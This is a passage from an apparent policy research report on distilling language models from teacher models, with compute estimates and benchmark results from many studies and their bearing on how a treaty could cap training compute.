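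These are gains in score at a fixed amount of text. The team doesn't report how much longer the model without a teacher would have needed to train to catch up, so we can't calculate a compute saving from the result. The team also left out the compute for the teacher's inference, which by the formula above was about 1.2 times that for the student's training. With the compute for both, the model without a teacher could have trained on nearly 1.1 trillion tokens. But the team distilled mainly because of a shortage of text. It trained its released 2- and 9-billion-parameter models on more than fifty times the compute-optimal number of tokens, where further text adds little.

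Others have found smaller effects. In the first experiment of *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), a 1.9-billion-parameter student learned from a 9-billion-parameter teacher on 100 billion tokens and did only marginally better than the same model without one. The later experiments of Lu and Liu make it possible to express the gain as text. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. An undistilled model of that size needed close to 80 billion to match its best benchmark gain of 4.3 percent, so the best teacher was worth roughly one and a half times the training. (This conversion is rough, since benchmark scores are noisy at this size.)

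Distillation saved compute with only one of the two best teachers. Inference with the teacher of the student's own size added a third to the student's compute, so distillation took slightly less compute overall than training on the extra text would have. Inference with the 8-billion-parameter teacher added 1.6 times the student's compute, which is more than the extra text would have required.

In Gemma-style comparisons, students may gain only because their teachers have read more text. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens and then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens. The distilled student still generally did better on ordinary benchmarks than one trained without distillation. Lu and Liu used a teacher that had the same size and amount of text as the student and differed only in its random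 seed, and the student's benchmark results still rose by 1.5 percent. Students evidently gain something from the probabilities themselves, so developers who run out of good text have a reason to distil whether or not they face a cap on training compute.

### Which abilities improve

Goyal and colleagues found that distillation helps most when a model can try a problem many times. They trained 1-billion-parameter students on 125 billion tokens, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, students trained with and without the teacher did about equally well on their first attempt. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the distilled student solved 27 percent of the problems at least once, and the undistilled student solved 23 percent. An undistilled student needed twice as much training text to match the distilled one. An amplify-and-distil loop could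 use this kind of improvement, because the loop picks the best of many attempts.

The saving disappears if the teacher's inference counts, because running the teacher took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, while another 125 billion tokens of ordinary training would have taken about $7.5 \times 10^{20}$. Goyal and colleagues object to counting the teacher's inference because a developer can compute the probabilities on cheap, separate GPUs that lack the fast connections needed for training, and because developers now often save the probabilities during the teacher's own training, when they have to compute them anyway. Both practices would weaken a treaty. Inspectors would find scattered GPUs much harder to spot than a large cluster, and probabilities saved before the treaty took effect would add no teacher inference to a later student's run.

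Distillation can also make a student worse at using information from its prompt. In the separate experiment where teacher and students shared a trillion tokens of training text, the advantage of distillation on such tasks shrank as the students got more text. At the full trillion, the distilled student did worse than the undistilled one at finding a fact in a long document and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to differences in how many next words are acceptable. Many words could follow "I work at", and the student learns about all of them from the teacher's probabilities. When the model has to copy a name from earlier in the text, only one word is right, and the training text already supplies it, so an imperfect teacher adds noise.

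The gains can be much bigger late in training. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which developers continue training on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo 2 family, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 60 billion more with and without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They then gave every version the same post-training.

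| Average score | No teacher | Standard distillation | Distillation on confident tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, after mid-training | 26.1 | 36.1 | 44.7 |
| Factual recall, after mid-training | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Reasoning, after post-training | 38.5 | 45.7 | 50.6 |
| Factual recall, after post-training | 27.5 | 27.4 | 28.2 |

Factual recall fell slightly because the student had already learned most of the facts on which the teacher was confident. It had learned 67 percent of the facts in the teacher's most confident fifth and 5 percent of those in the least confident fifth. For the remaining facts, the teacher spread its probability over many answers, and matching that spread pushed the student toward the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training does. He et al. address this by matching the teacher on the 20 percent of tokens where it is most confident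 and using ordinary training on the rest (last column).

Part of the gain in reasoning came from the student learning early some of what post-training would have taught it anyway, since the teacher had already been through post-training and the student hadn't. The student's lead under the new method shrank from 71 to 32 percent once both versions had been post-trained, which is still a large lead for such a short period of distillation. The teacher's inference used about 3.5 percent as much compute as the student's original pre-training.

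Late distillation would keep the project in the worked example under the cap even if the rule counts the teacher's inference. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher supplies probabilities for only the last 75 billion of the student's 5 trillion tokens, about the same share as in this experiment. Its inference then takes $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, instead of $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the whole text, and the project totals $9.6 \times 10^{23}$. The teacher would be about 13 times the student's size. He and colleagues also tried that ratio, using a 13-billion-parameter teacher, and the student's reasoning score was only slightly lower, at 42.1. It is unknown whether the effect holds for a student thirty times larger.

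### The direction of the divergence

*MiniLLM* (2023) argued for training small students with the reverse KL divergence instead of the forward one. Suppose a teacher gives 49.5 percent each to two good continuations and 1 percent to a bad one. One student puts 98 percent on a single good continuation and 1 percent on each of the others, while a second student gives each of the three a third. Reverse KL is lower for the first student, and forward KL is lower for the second.

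| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Backs one good continuation | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spreads evenly over all three | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The second student has the lower forward divergence but will write the bad continuation a third of the time. The first student, which has the lower reverse divergence, has lost some variety but nearly always writes something sensible.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that later developers have increasingly adopted the reverse form. It adds that when the vocabulary is large and the teacher is much bigger than the student, the reverse divergence can be low even if the student matches the teacher poorly on all but the leading tokens. The better choice seems to depend on the stage of training. In the mid-training experiment, the reverse form gave a reasoning score 2.9 points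 higher on the confident tokens, while researchers at NVIDIA found the forward form better for retraining a pruned model. On fixed text, the choice has almost no effect on the FLOP used, so a compute cap doesn't limit improvements of this kind.

### Students cut from their teachers

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network to make a smaller one. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA developed a method called Minitron, described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They run 1,024 samples of text through a large model and record how strongly each neuron, attention head (which gathers information from earlier tokens) and channel (which carries information between layers) responds. They delete the components that respond least, then train the remaining network to match the original model's probabilities.

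NVIDIA researchers pruned Nemotron-4 15B, which had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, to 8 billion parameters and retrained it by distillation on 94 billion tokens. The smaller model scored 63.8 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 66.6 for the original. An older NVIDIA model of about the same size, trained from scratch on forty times as many tokens, scored 54.7. That model came from an earlier generation with different training data, so the factor of forty overstates what pruning and distillation achieved by themselves. A comparison between 4-billion-parameter models isolates their effect better. HellaSwag, in the table, tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a short passage.

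| Starting point | Teacher used | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random weights | No | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from 15B | No | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B | Yes | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from the 8B version | Yes | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so only the pruned and distilled models scored clearly above chance. Muralidharan and colleagues trained these models on fewer tokens to offset the compute used to run the teacher, and they describe the 100- and 150-billion-token runs as equal in compute. By the FLOP figures they give elsewhere, the distilled runs used about one and a half times as much compute as the 150-billion-token runs. However, the ordinary 400-billion-token run used nearly twice as much compute as the distilled runs and still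 scored close to chance.

Muralidharan and colleagues report that training the largest model and cutting the other two from it reduced the compute for the whole family by a factor of 1.8. Their calculation omits the teacher's inference, but including it lowers the factor only to about 1.77 because the retraining is so short. Including it makes more difference for the 8-billion-parameter model alone, where the saving over a full training run falls from 40-fold to about 25-fold.

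A pruned student starts with weights already trained using someone else's compute, which is important under a compute cap. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and running the teacher took another $3 \times 10^{21}$. Training the 15-billion-parameter original took around $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A compute record that began with the retraining would cover about 1 percent of the computation behind the model, even with the teacher's inference included.

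In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) measured how much a student gains from inherited weights and how much from a teacher's probabilities. They cut a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active on any token, to 23 billion parameters, with 2 billion active. After training on 120 billion tokens, a student with both inherited weights and a teacher averaged 73.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 82.7 for the original model. A student with inherited weights but no teacher averaged 70.0, and one with a teacher but random initial weights averaged 61.7. Inherited weights therefore added about 12 points, and the teacher's probabilities added 3.5. They didn't train a student with neither, so the results don't show how much the teacher helps a model that starts from random weights. Longer training would probably narrow the 12-point gap, since a student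 that starts from random weights has more left to learn.

Pruning requires the parent's weights, but the developer doesn't need to have trained the parent. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), NVIDIA's researchers applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies it to a Polish-language model. Under a treaty, any sufficiently strong open-weight model could serve as the parent.

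How much a developer can prune is less clear. Pruning from 15 billion parameters to 4 billion worked better in two steps than in one (see the last two rows of the table above). Tang and colleagues also got better results on most benchmarks by pruning in two stages, with the MMLU score rising from 75.9 to 77.4 over 400 billion tokens. In the worked example, cutting the 400-billion-parameter teacher to 30 billion would be a thirteen-fold reduction. These experiments went no further than about fourfold, so the developer might do better to start with a smaller parent model.

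### Savings once the teacher's work counts

Only one of the comparisons so far, the NVIDIA test with 4-billion-parameter students, tried to include the compute used for the teacher's inference. The formula $N_T/3N_S$ gives an estimate for all of them.

| Experiment | Student's parameters | Teacher's parameters | Tokens | Teacher's inference ÷ student's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Team | 2 billion | 7 billion | 500 billion | 1.2 |
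| *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* | 1.9 billion | 9 billion | 100 billion | 1.6 |
| Lu and Liu, largest teacher | 1.7 billion | 8 billion | 50 billion | 1.6 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 1 billion | 8 billion | 125 billion to 1 trillion | 2.7 |
| He and colleagues | 1 billion | 7 billion | 60 billion | 2.3 |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 8.3 billion | 15.6 billion | 94 billion | 0.6 |
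| Tang and colleagues | 2 billion active | 3 billion active | 120 billion | 0.5 |

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured electricity use directly. On a single H100, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes, either on the answers in existing datasets or with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. They ran the teacher once over the data and stored its 100 highest logits at each position. Their quality score is the average share of the teacher's benchmark results that the student reached.

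| Student | Ordinary fine-tuning: total kWh | Quality | Distillation: student's training, kWh | Distillation: teacher's logits, kWh | Distillation: total kWh | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 | 0.69 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 | 0.90 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 28.4 | 0.78 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 | 0.99 | 30.1 | 11.0 | 42.5 | 0.82 |

If only the student's training counts, distillation used 17 percent less energy than ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest student and 9 percent less for the largest, because distilled students stopped improving sooner. With everything counted, it used 2.4 times as much energy for the smallest student and 1.2 times as much for the largest. Training on teacher-generated text gave almost the same totals, since generating the text took 10.6 kWh.

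Sharing the stored logits spreads the teacher's 11 kWh over more students. Distillation breaks even on energy at about ten students of 1 billion parameters, five or six of 7 billion, or four of 13 billion, but the two larger students were clearly worse than those trained without a teacher. The comparison may be unfair to distillation, because the baseline's mathematics data came from a published collection of distilled reasoning traces. The students without a teacher had in effect learned from one too, and the energy totals leave out what that model used. The runs were also small, at around 30 million tokens each, and provide little evidence about pre-training.

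Lambert and Luccioni recommend that developers publish their teachers' stored outputs and reuse them before generating new ones. This is a sensible way to save energy, but under a compute cap it would also let many developers learn from a large teacher without any teacher inference appearing in their own records.

### Larger students and unfamiliar tasks

All of these experiments measure what a teacher adds to a student of a given size, and the students are small. None of the distilled students took more than about $10^{22}$ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft. The benefit shows no sign of disappearing up to 8 billion parameters. When Lu and Liu paired an 8-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size and training, the student's benchmark results rose by 3.1 percent, twice the gain in the same test at 1.7 billion. But none of the experiments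 used a larger student, and one trained right up to the limit would be well outside the range tested.

Lu and Liu measured perplexity on 11 bodies of text unlike the educational web pages their students had learned from, including court judgments, medical questions and computer code. Distillation improved perplexity on these texts by up to 8.9 percent, compared with at most 4.3 percent on held-out text from the training source. This is some evidence against the idea that students only learn to imitate the teacher on familiar material. But predicting an unfamiliar kind of document is very different from solving a new kind of problem, and the benchmarks in these studies are mostly standard school and general-knowledge tests. The closest these studies come to testing adaptation to new information is the set of questions whose passages contradict what the model already knows. On those questions,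 the student trained on a trillion tokens did worse with a teacher than without one.

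## Experiments with students trained on a teacher's written answers

Output distillation takes far less compute than logit distillation, as the worked example showed, but early experiments suggested that it also worked much less well. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers, and some reported that their students came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

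### Students that copied style

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 50,000 of the conversations came from a single sharing website. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70 percent of the students' answers as equal or better.

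However, training on the conversations didn't raise benchmark scores for general knowledge, programming or factual questions, and it sometimes lowered them. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions on which ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Training data | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
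| 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13 percent of the time, the student with the most training did so 81 percent of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, did so 83 percent of the time. Nearly all of the students' answers sounded authoritative, including the wrong ones, and crowd workers without expertise often missed the errors.

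The last row of the table shows an exception, in which a student could get much closer to ChatGPT on one narrow task if all its training data concerned that task. For broad ability, a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) helped much more than extra ChatGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that nearly all of a model's ability comes from pre-training and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it to use what it has already learned. If that held generally, output distillation would do little to weaken a compute cap, since copying that takes little compute could not replace the pre-training that the cap restricts. They allowed that a much larger and more varied set of answers might work, perhaps one approaching the scale of pre-training.

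### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Over the next two years, models such as Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 began to show users long reasoning traces, which developers could copy. A typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 gives a result and perhaps a short explanation, while a reasoning trace also includes false starts, checks and corrections, so a student can learn the procedure that led to the answer.

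*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known demonstration. It comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which American rivals have accused of distilling their models. The teacher has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any token, and DeepSeek trained it to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The company had a partly trained version attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on subjects such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on all of them, without reinforcement learning.

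The results below are percentages. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 has easier contest problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
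| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on science and programming. Science scores rose steadily with the student's size, while contest mathematics scores had nearly levelled off by 14 billion parameters.

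DeepSeek doesn't report how much compute it used to train the students, but the size of the dataset allows an estimate. The dataset holds 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each student on it for two or three passes. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the rule of six gives between $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. This range includes the $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ from the second case of the worked example. Writing the answers that DeepSeek kept would have taken the teacher only about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Including the discarded attempts, the company used 5,000 GPU hours to create the data.

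DeepSeek also tested whether the student could learn the same skills without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation only | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

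Reinforcement learning also took more compute. Each step used 512 attempts. If these were as long on average as the distillation examples, writing them and training on them took around $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly three or four times as much as distillation. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek used for the teacher's own reasoning training (a total that includes making the data). Under a treaty, however, a developer who uses an existing teacher would leave those hours out too.

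### How many traces a student needs

Training on a thousand examples can improve a student model substantially. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 7 GPU hours. Its score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 49.0 to 56.6 percent on GPQA Diamond.

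At half of peak speed, 7 hours on an H100 comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The largest ChatGPT imitation run from 2023 used almost exactly the same amount and produced no gains on the benchmarks. Compute therefore can't explain why the later student did better. It started from a far stronger base model, its examples contained full reasoning, and most of the tests were in mathematics, where that kind of reasoning helps most.

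Choosing the examples well also mattered. The student scored 36.7 percent on AIME when trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours, yet the student scored 53.3 percent, hardly better than with the chosen 1,000. These differences are rough, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised the score further, to 56.7 percent, with a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. They can also cut the reasoning off early, and they present the resulting curve, in which scores rise with the length of the reasoning, as a main result. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that this curve comes mostly from cutting the reasoning short, which lowers scores, and that it appears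 in models with or without distillation. The curve is therefore poor evidence that the student learned from the traces to use extra time. The rise from 26.7 to 50.0 percent doesn't depend on budget forcing.

However, the student trained on a thousand traces performed worse than a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek's 800,000. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied larger datasets in more than a thousand controlled experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples. Their 7-billion-parameter students improved with each generation of the data, which became larger and better chosen.

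| Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

Some of their findings suggest that distillation is easier than one might expect. The teacher can answer each question 16 times, so a developer who runs short of good questions can still enlarge the dataset. Removing wrong answers brought no significant benefit. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, which is weaker than DeepSeek-R1 on most of their tests and a small fraction of its total size. Students averaged 71.6 percent in mathematics with QwQ-32B as the teacher and 64.8 percent with DeepSeek-R1. This agrees with the logit experiments in which a stronger teacher produced a worse student, and it means that a treaty restricting only the largest models would leave good teachers available.

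If these traces were about as long as DeepSeek's, training the student took around $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP for each pass over the 1.2 million examples, and generating the traces with QwQ took around $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

### Letting the student write

Alibaba used on-policy distillation for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. The smaller models learned first from the large models' written answers, then from the large models' probabilities on text the smaller models had written. This took a tenth of the GPU hours that the four stages would have needed for a small model and produced better results.

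Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported a similar saving later in 2025. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a mathematics model reached 70 percent on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. Both GPU-hour figures probably come from Alibaba's experiments. Reinforcement learning gives the student one reward for an entire attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long, without indicating which step went wrong. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a teacher gives feedback on every token, and reports that NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers in this way for a single model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

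The table compares the compute for all these students. The conversion from GPU hours to FLOP assumes H100-class chips running at half of peak speed, which is generous for this kind of training.

| Student | Learned from | GPU hours | Estimated training FLOP | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B imitating ChatGPT | 150 million tokens of conversation | – | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | – |
| s1, 32B | 1,000 traces | 7 | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 50.0 |
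| Same, with the whole pool | 59,000 traces | 394 | $7 \times 10^{20}$ | 53.3 |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 1.2 million traces | – | $3 \times 10^{20}$ per pass | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 804,745 answers | – | $1.7$ to $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 72.6 |
| Thinking Machines' mathematics model | Teacher's scores on its own answers | 1,800 | at most $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 70 |

Each of these runs used less than half a percent of the $10^{24}$ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow. A developer who had used 99 percent of the allowance on pre-training could still do any one of these runs without exceeding it.

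On-policy distillation requires extra hardware that GPU-hour counts can leave out. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, points out that the developer has to run the teacher throughout training. Running DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher takes at least one additional server of the size the developers used for all their own training. They chose reinforcement learning alone, which took 13,109 GPU hours and cost about $26,000.

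The training can also fail. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary on-policy distillation with a modified version. On logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with the ordinary method improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training and never matched that of its 8-billion-parameter teacher. With the modified version, the student surpassed the teacher. On AIME 2024, the modified version raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10 percent to above 41 percent in 150 updates. Reinforcement learning reached only 25 percent in the same number of updates, and 35 percent after 240.

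A developer with no stronger teacher may try using the student itself as the teacher, with the solution to each problem added to its prompt. This would be a form of the amplify-and-distil loop that takes little compute. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried it on five models that already wrote long reasoning traces, and accuracy on recent mathematics contests fell by up to 17 percent of its starting value. Knowing the answer evidently doesn't make a model good at teaching how to find it. The loop might still work with other kinds of amplification, such as choosing the best of many attempts made without seeing the solution, but this experiment counts against the assumption that any advantage given to the teacher will pass to the student.

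### Small students and weak base models

Long traces can do a small student more harm than good. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on two versions of the solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. A reasoning model wrote the long version, with frequent reconsideration of earlier steps, and an ordinary model of the same size wrote the short one. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

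| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama models followed the same pattern, and the change again fell between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest students also learned better from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues partly remedied the problem by mixing one long trace with every four short solutions, which raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

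Size is probably only part of the explanation. Training on long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly lack the knowledge to follow the reasoning. DeepSeek's smallest student also started from a specialised mathematics model, and with 800,000 examples instead of 7,500 it reached 28.9 percent on AIME. Small students seem able to learn from long traces, but they need many more of them or better preparation.

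The student's pre-training therefore matters, and many of the base models in these experiments had a lot of it. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that would be about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than three times the cap in the MIRI draft, so neither DeepSeek's best Qwen student nor s1 would be legal to build from scratch under it. A developer could build them only on a base model that existed before the treaty. The 7-billion-parameter version, at around $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, would be legal. The best evidence of what a fully legal student can do therefore comes from models like OpenThinker3, which scored 69 percent on AIME 2024, close to DeepSeek's much larger students. The 30-billion-parameter student in the worked example has seen only 5 trillion tokens, and would probably gain less from the same traces than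 Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model did.

### Unfamiliar tests and long tasks

Students could do well on a test because their training data contains similar problems. Guha and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside several tests until they had finished designing their dataset. OpenThinker3 scored 69.0 percent on AIME 2024, which they had used to guide the design, and 53.3 on AIME 2025, one of the tests they set aside. In their measurements, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student fell by a similar amount, from 51.3 to 38.0, while DeepSeek reports a drop of only about 5 points for the teacher. This suggests that the students' skill is somewhat less robust than the teacher's. The skill is still real, since on another new contest, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025, OpenThinker3 scored 42.7 percent and the model without reasoning training scored 2.0.

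Even on a familiar test, scores depend on who runs it. DeepSeek reported that its 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 percent for the same model.

The clearest failure was on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, where long reasoning is of little use to a model that doesn't know the relevant facts. Guha and colleagues compared nine models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the one with no reasoning training scored highest, at 12.7 percent. OpenThinker3 scored 10.2 percent.

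Small models have since become much better at contest mathematics, but their abilities are still uneven. Sebastian Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* discusses a 3-billion-parameter model that scores 94.3 percent on AIME 2026. It scores 70.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models exceed 80. Its developers say they didn't train it to use tools or to program as an agent. They trained it with both self-distillation and reinforcement learning, and no published test separates the effects of the two.

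The evidence is thinnest for work as an agent, in which a model carries out a long task by running commands and reacting to the results. DeepSeek's dataset consists almost entirely of single questions and answers, which the company says may limit what its models can do in longer exchanges, and it reported its students' results only for mathematics, science questions and programming contests. The teacher also gained less from reasoning training on practical work. Its AIME score roughly doubled, from 39.2 for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model to 79.8, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs in software projects, rose only from 42.0 to 49.2.

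Researchers have begun to study such tasks directly. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) includes a test on SWE-bench Verified in which the student may use tools up to 75 times on each problem, within a limit of 65,536 tokens. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle to learning from records of work this long. If the teacher in the worked example produced 100,000 of them at full length, or 6.6 billion tokens, then by the usual rules generating them would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and training the student on them about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$. The build-up of small errors over a long task is a bigger concern, and contest scores don't measure how well a distilled model recovers from such errors.

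### Whether traces draw out ability or add it

Muennighoff and colleagues explain their success by supposing that the base model had already learned to reason from its trillions of tokens of training data, which included a great deal of worked reasoning. On this view, the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. Gudibande and colleagues had a similar view of fine-tuning in general, but they used it to explain a failure.

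Several findings support the idea that students learn a way of working from the teacher's answers more than they learn correct content. Graders judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the s1 dataset correct, so the student can't have gained much by learning right answers from them. Guha and colleagues likewise found little benefit in removing wrong answers. Li and colleagues found that the tokens that changed most in the students' predictions were mainly words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which mark a way of working and carry no mathematical content.

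In the OpenThoughts project, scores were still rising after the first million examples, though better selection accounts for part of that. If traces only activated an existing ability, a few thousand should do almost as much as a million. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also evidence against the activation view. Reinforcement learning builds on a model's own successful attempts, so it is a natural way to draw out what the model can already do, yet it left the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model far behind the distilled version. However, 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning may not have been enough to draw everything out.

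A better test is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the share of problems it solves on the first try should rise much more than the share it solves at least once in 64 tries. Alibaba reports that distillation improved both measures for its small Qwen3 models. The earlier logit experiments had a similar result with 16 attempts at school mathematics. These results are hard to explain by reliability alone, although it might take thousands of attempts, not 64, to show everything a model can do.

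The most plausible reading is that traces can teach a student skills but little knowledge. The student learns a few methods from a small number of examples and more from a larger number, and applies them to facts it already has. That would explain why students improve so much in contest mathematics, which needs few facts, and hardly at all on Humanity's Last Exam. It also fits the mid-training experiment in which a teacher's probabilities greatly improved reasoning but barely changed factual recall.

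Both views pose a problem for a treaty. If traces mostly draw out existing ability, a cap on pre-training limits how capable any new student can become, but existing open-weight models are more capable than they look, and anyone with 7 GPU hours and a good set of examples can draw out that ability. If traces mostly add ability, a developer can keep improving a legal model by obtaining more of the teacher's text, and the extra training will add little to its recorded compute.

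Newer base models make the question harder to settle, because their pre-training text may already contain reasoning traces from other models. A student's apparent latent ability could then come from earlier distillation. To address this problem, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared. The model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version, so the base model had at least some latent ability to reason. DeepSeek didn't distil its teacher into the same model, which would have shown how much the traces could add.

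## Released models and reported extraction campaigns

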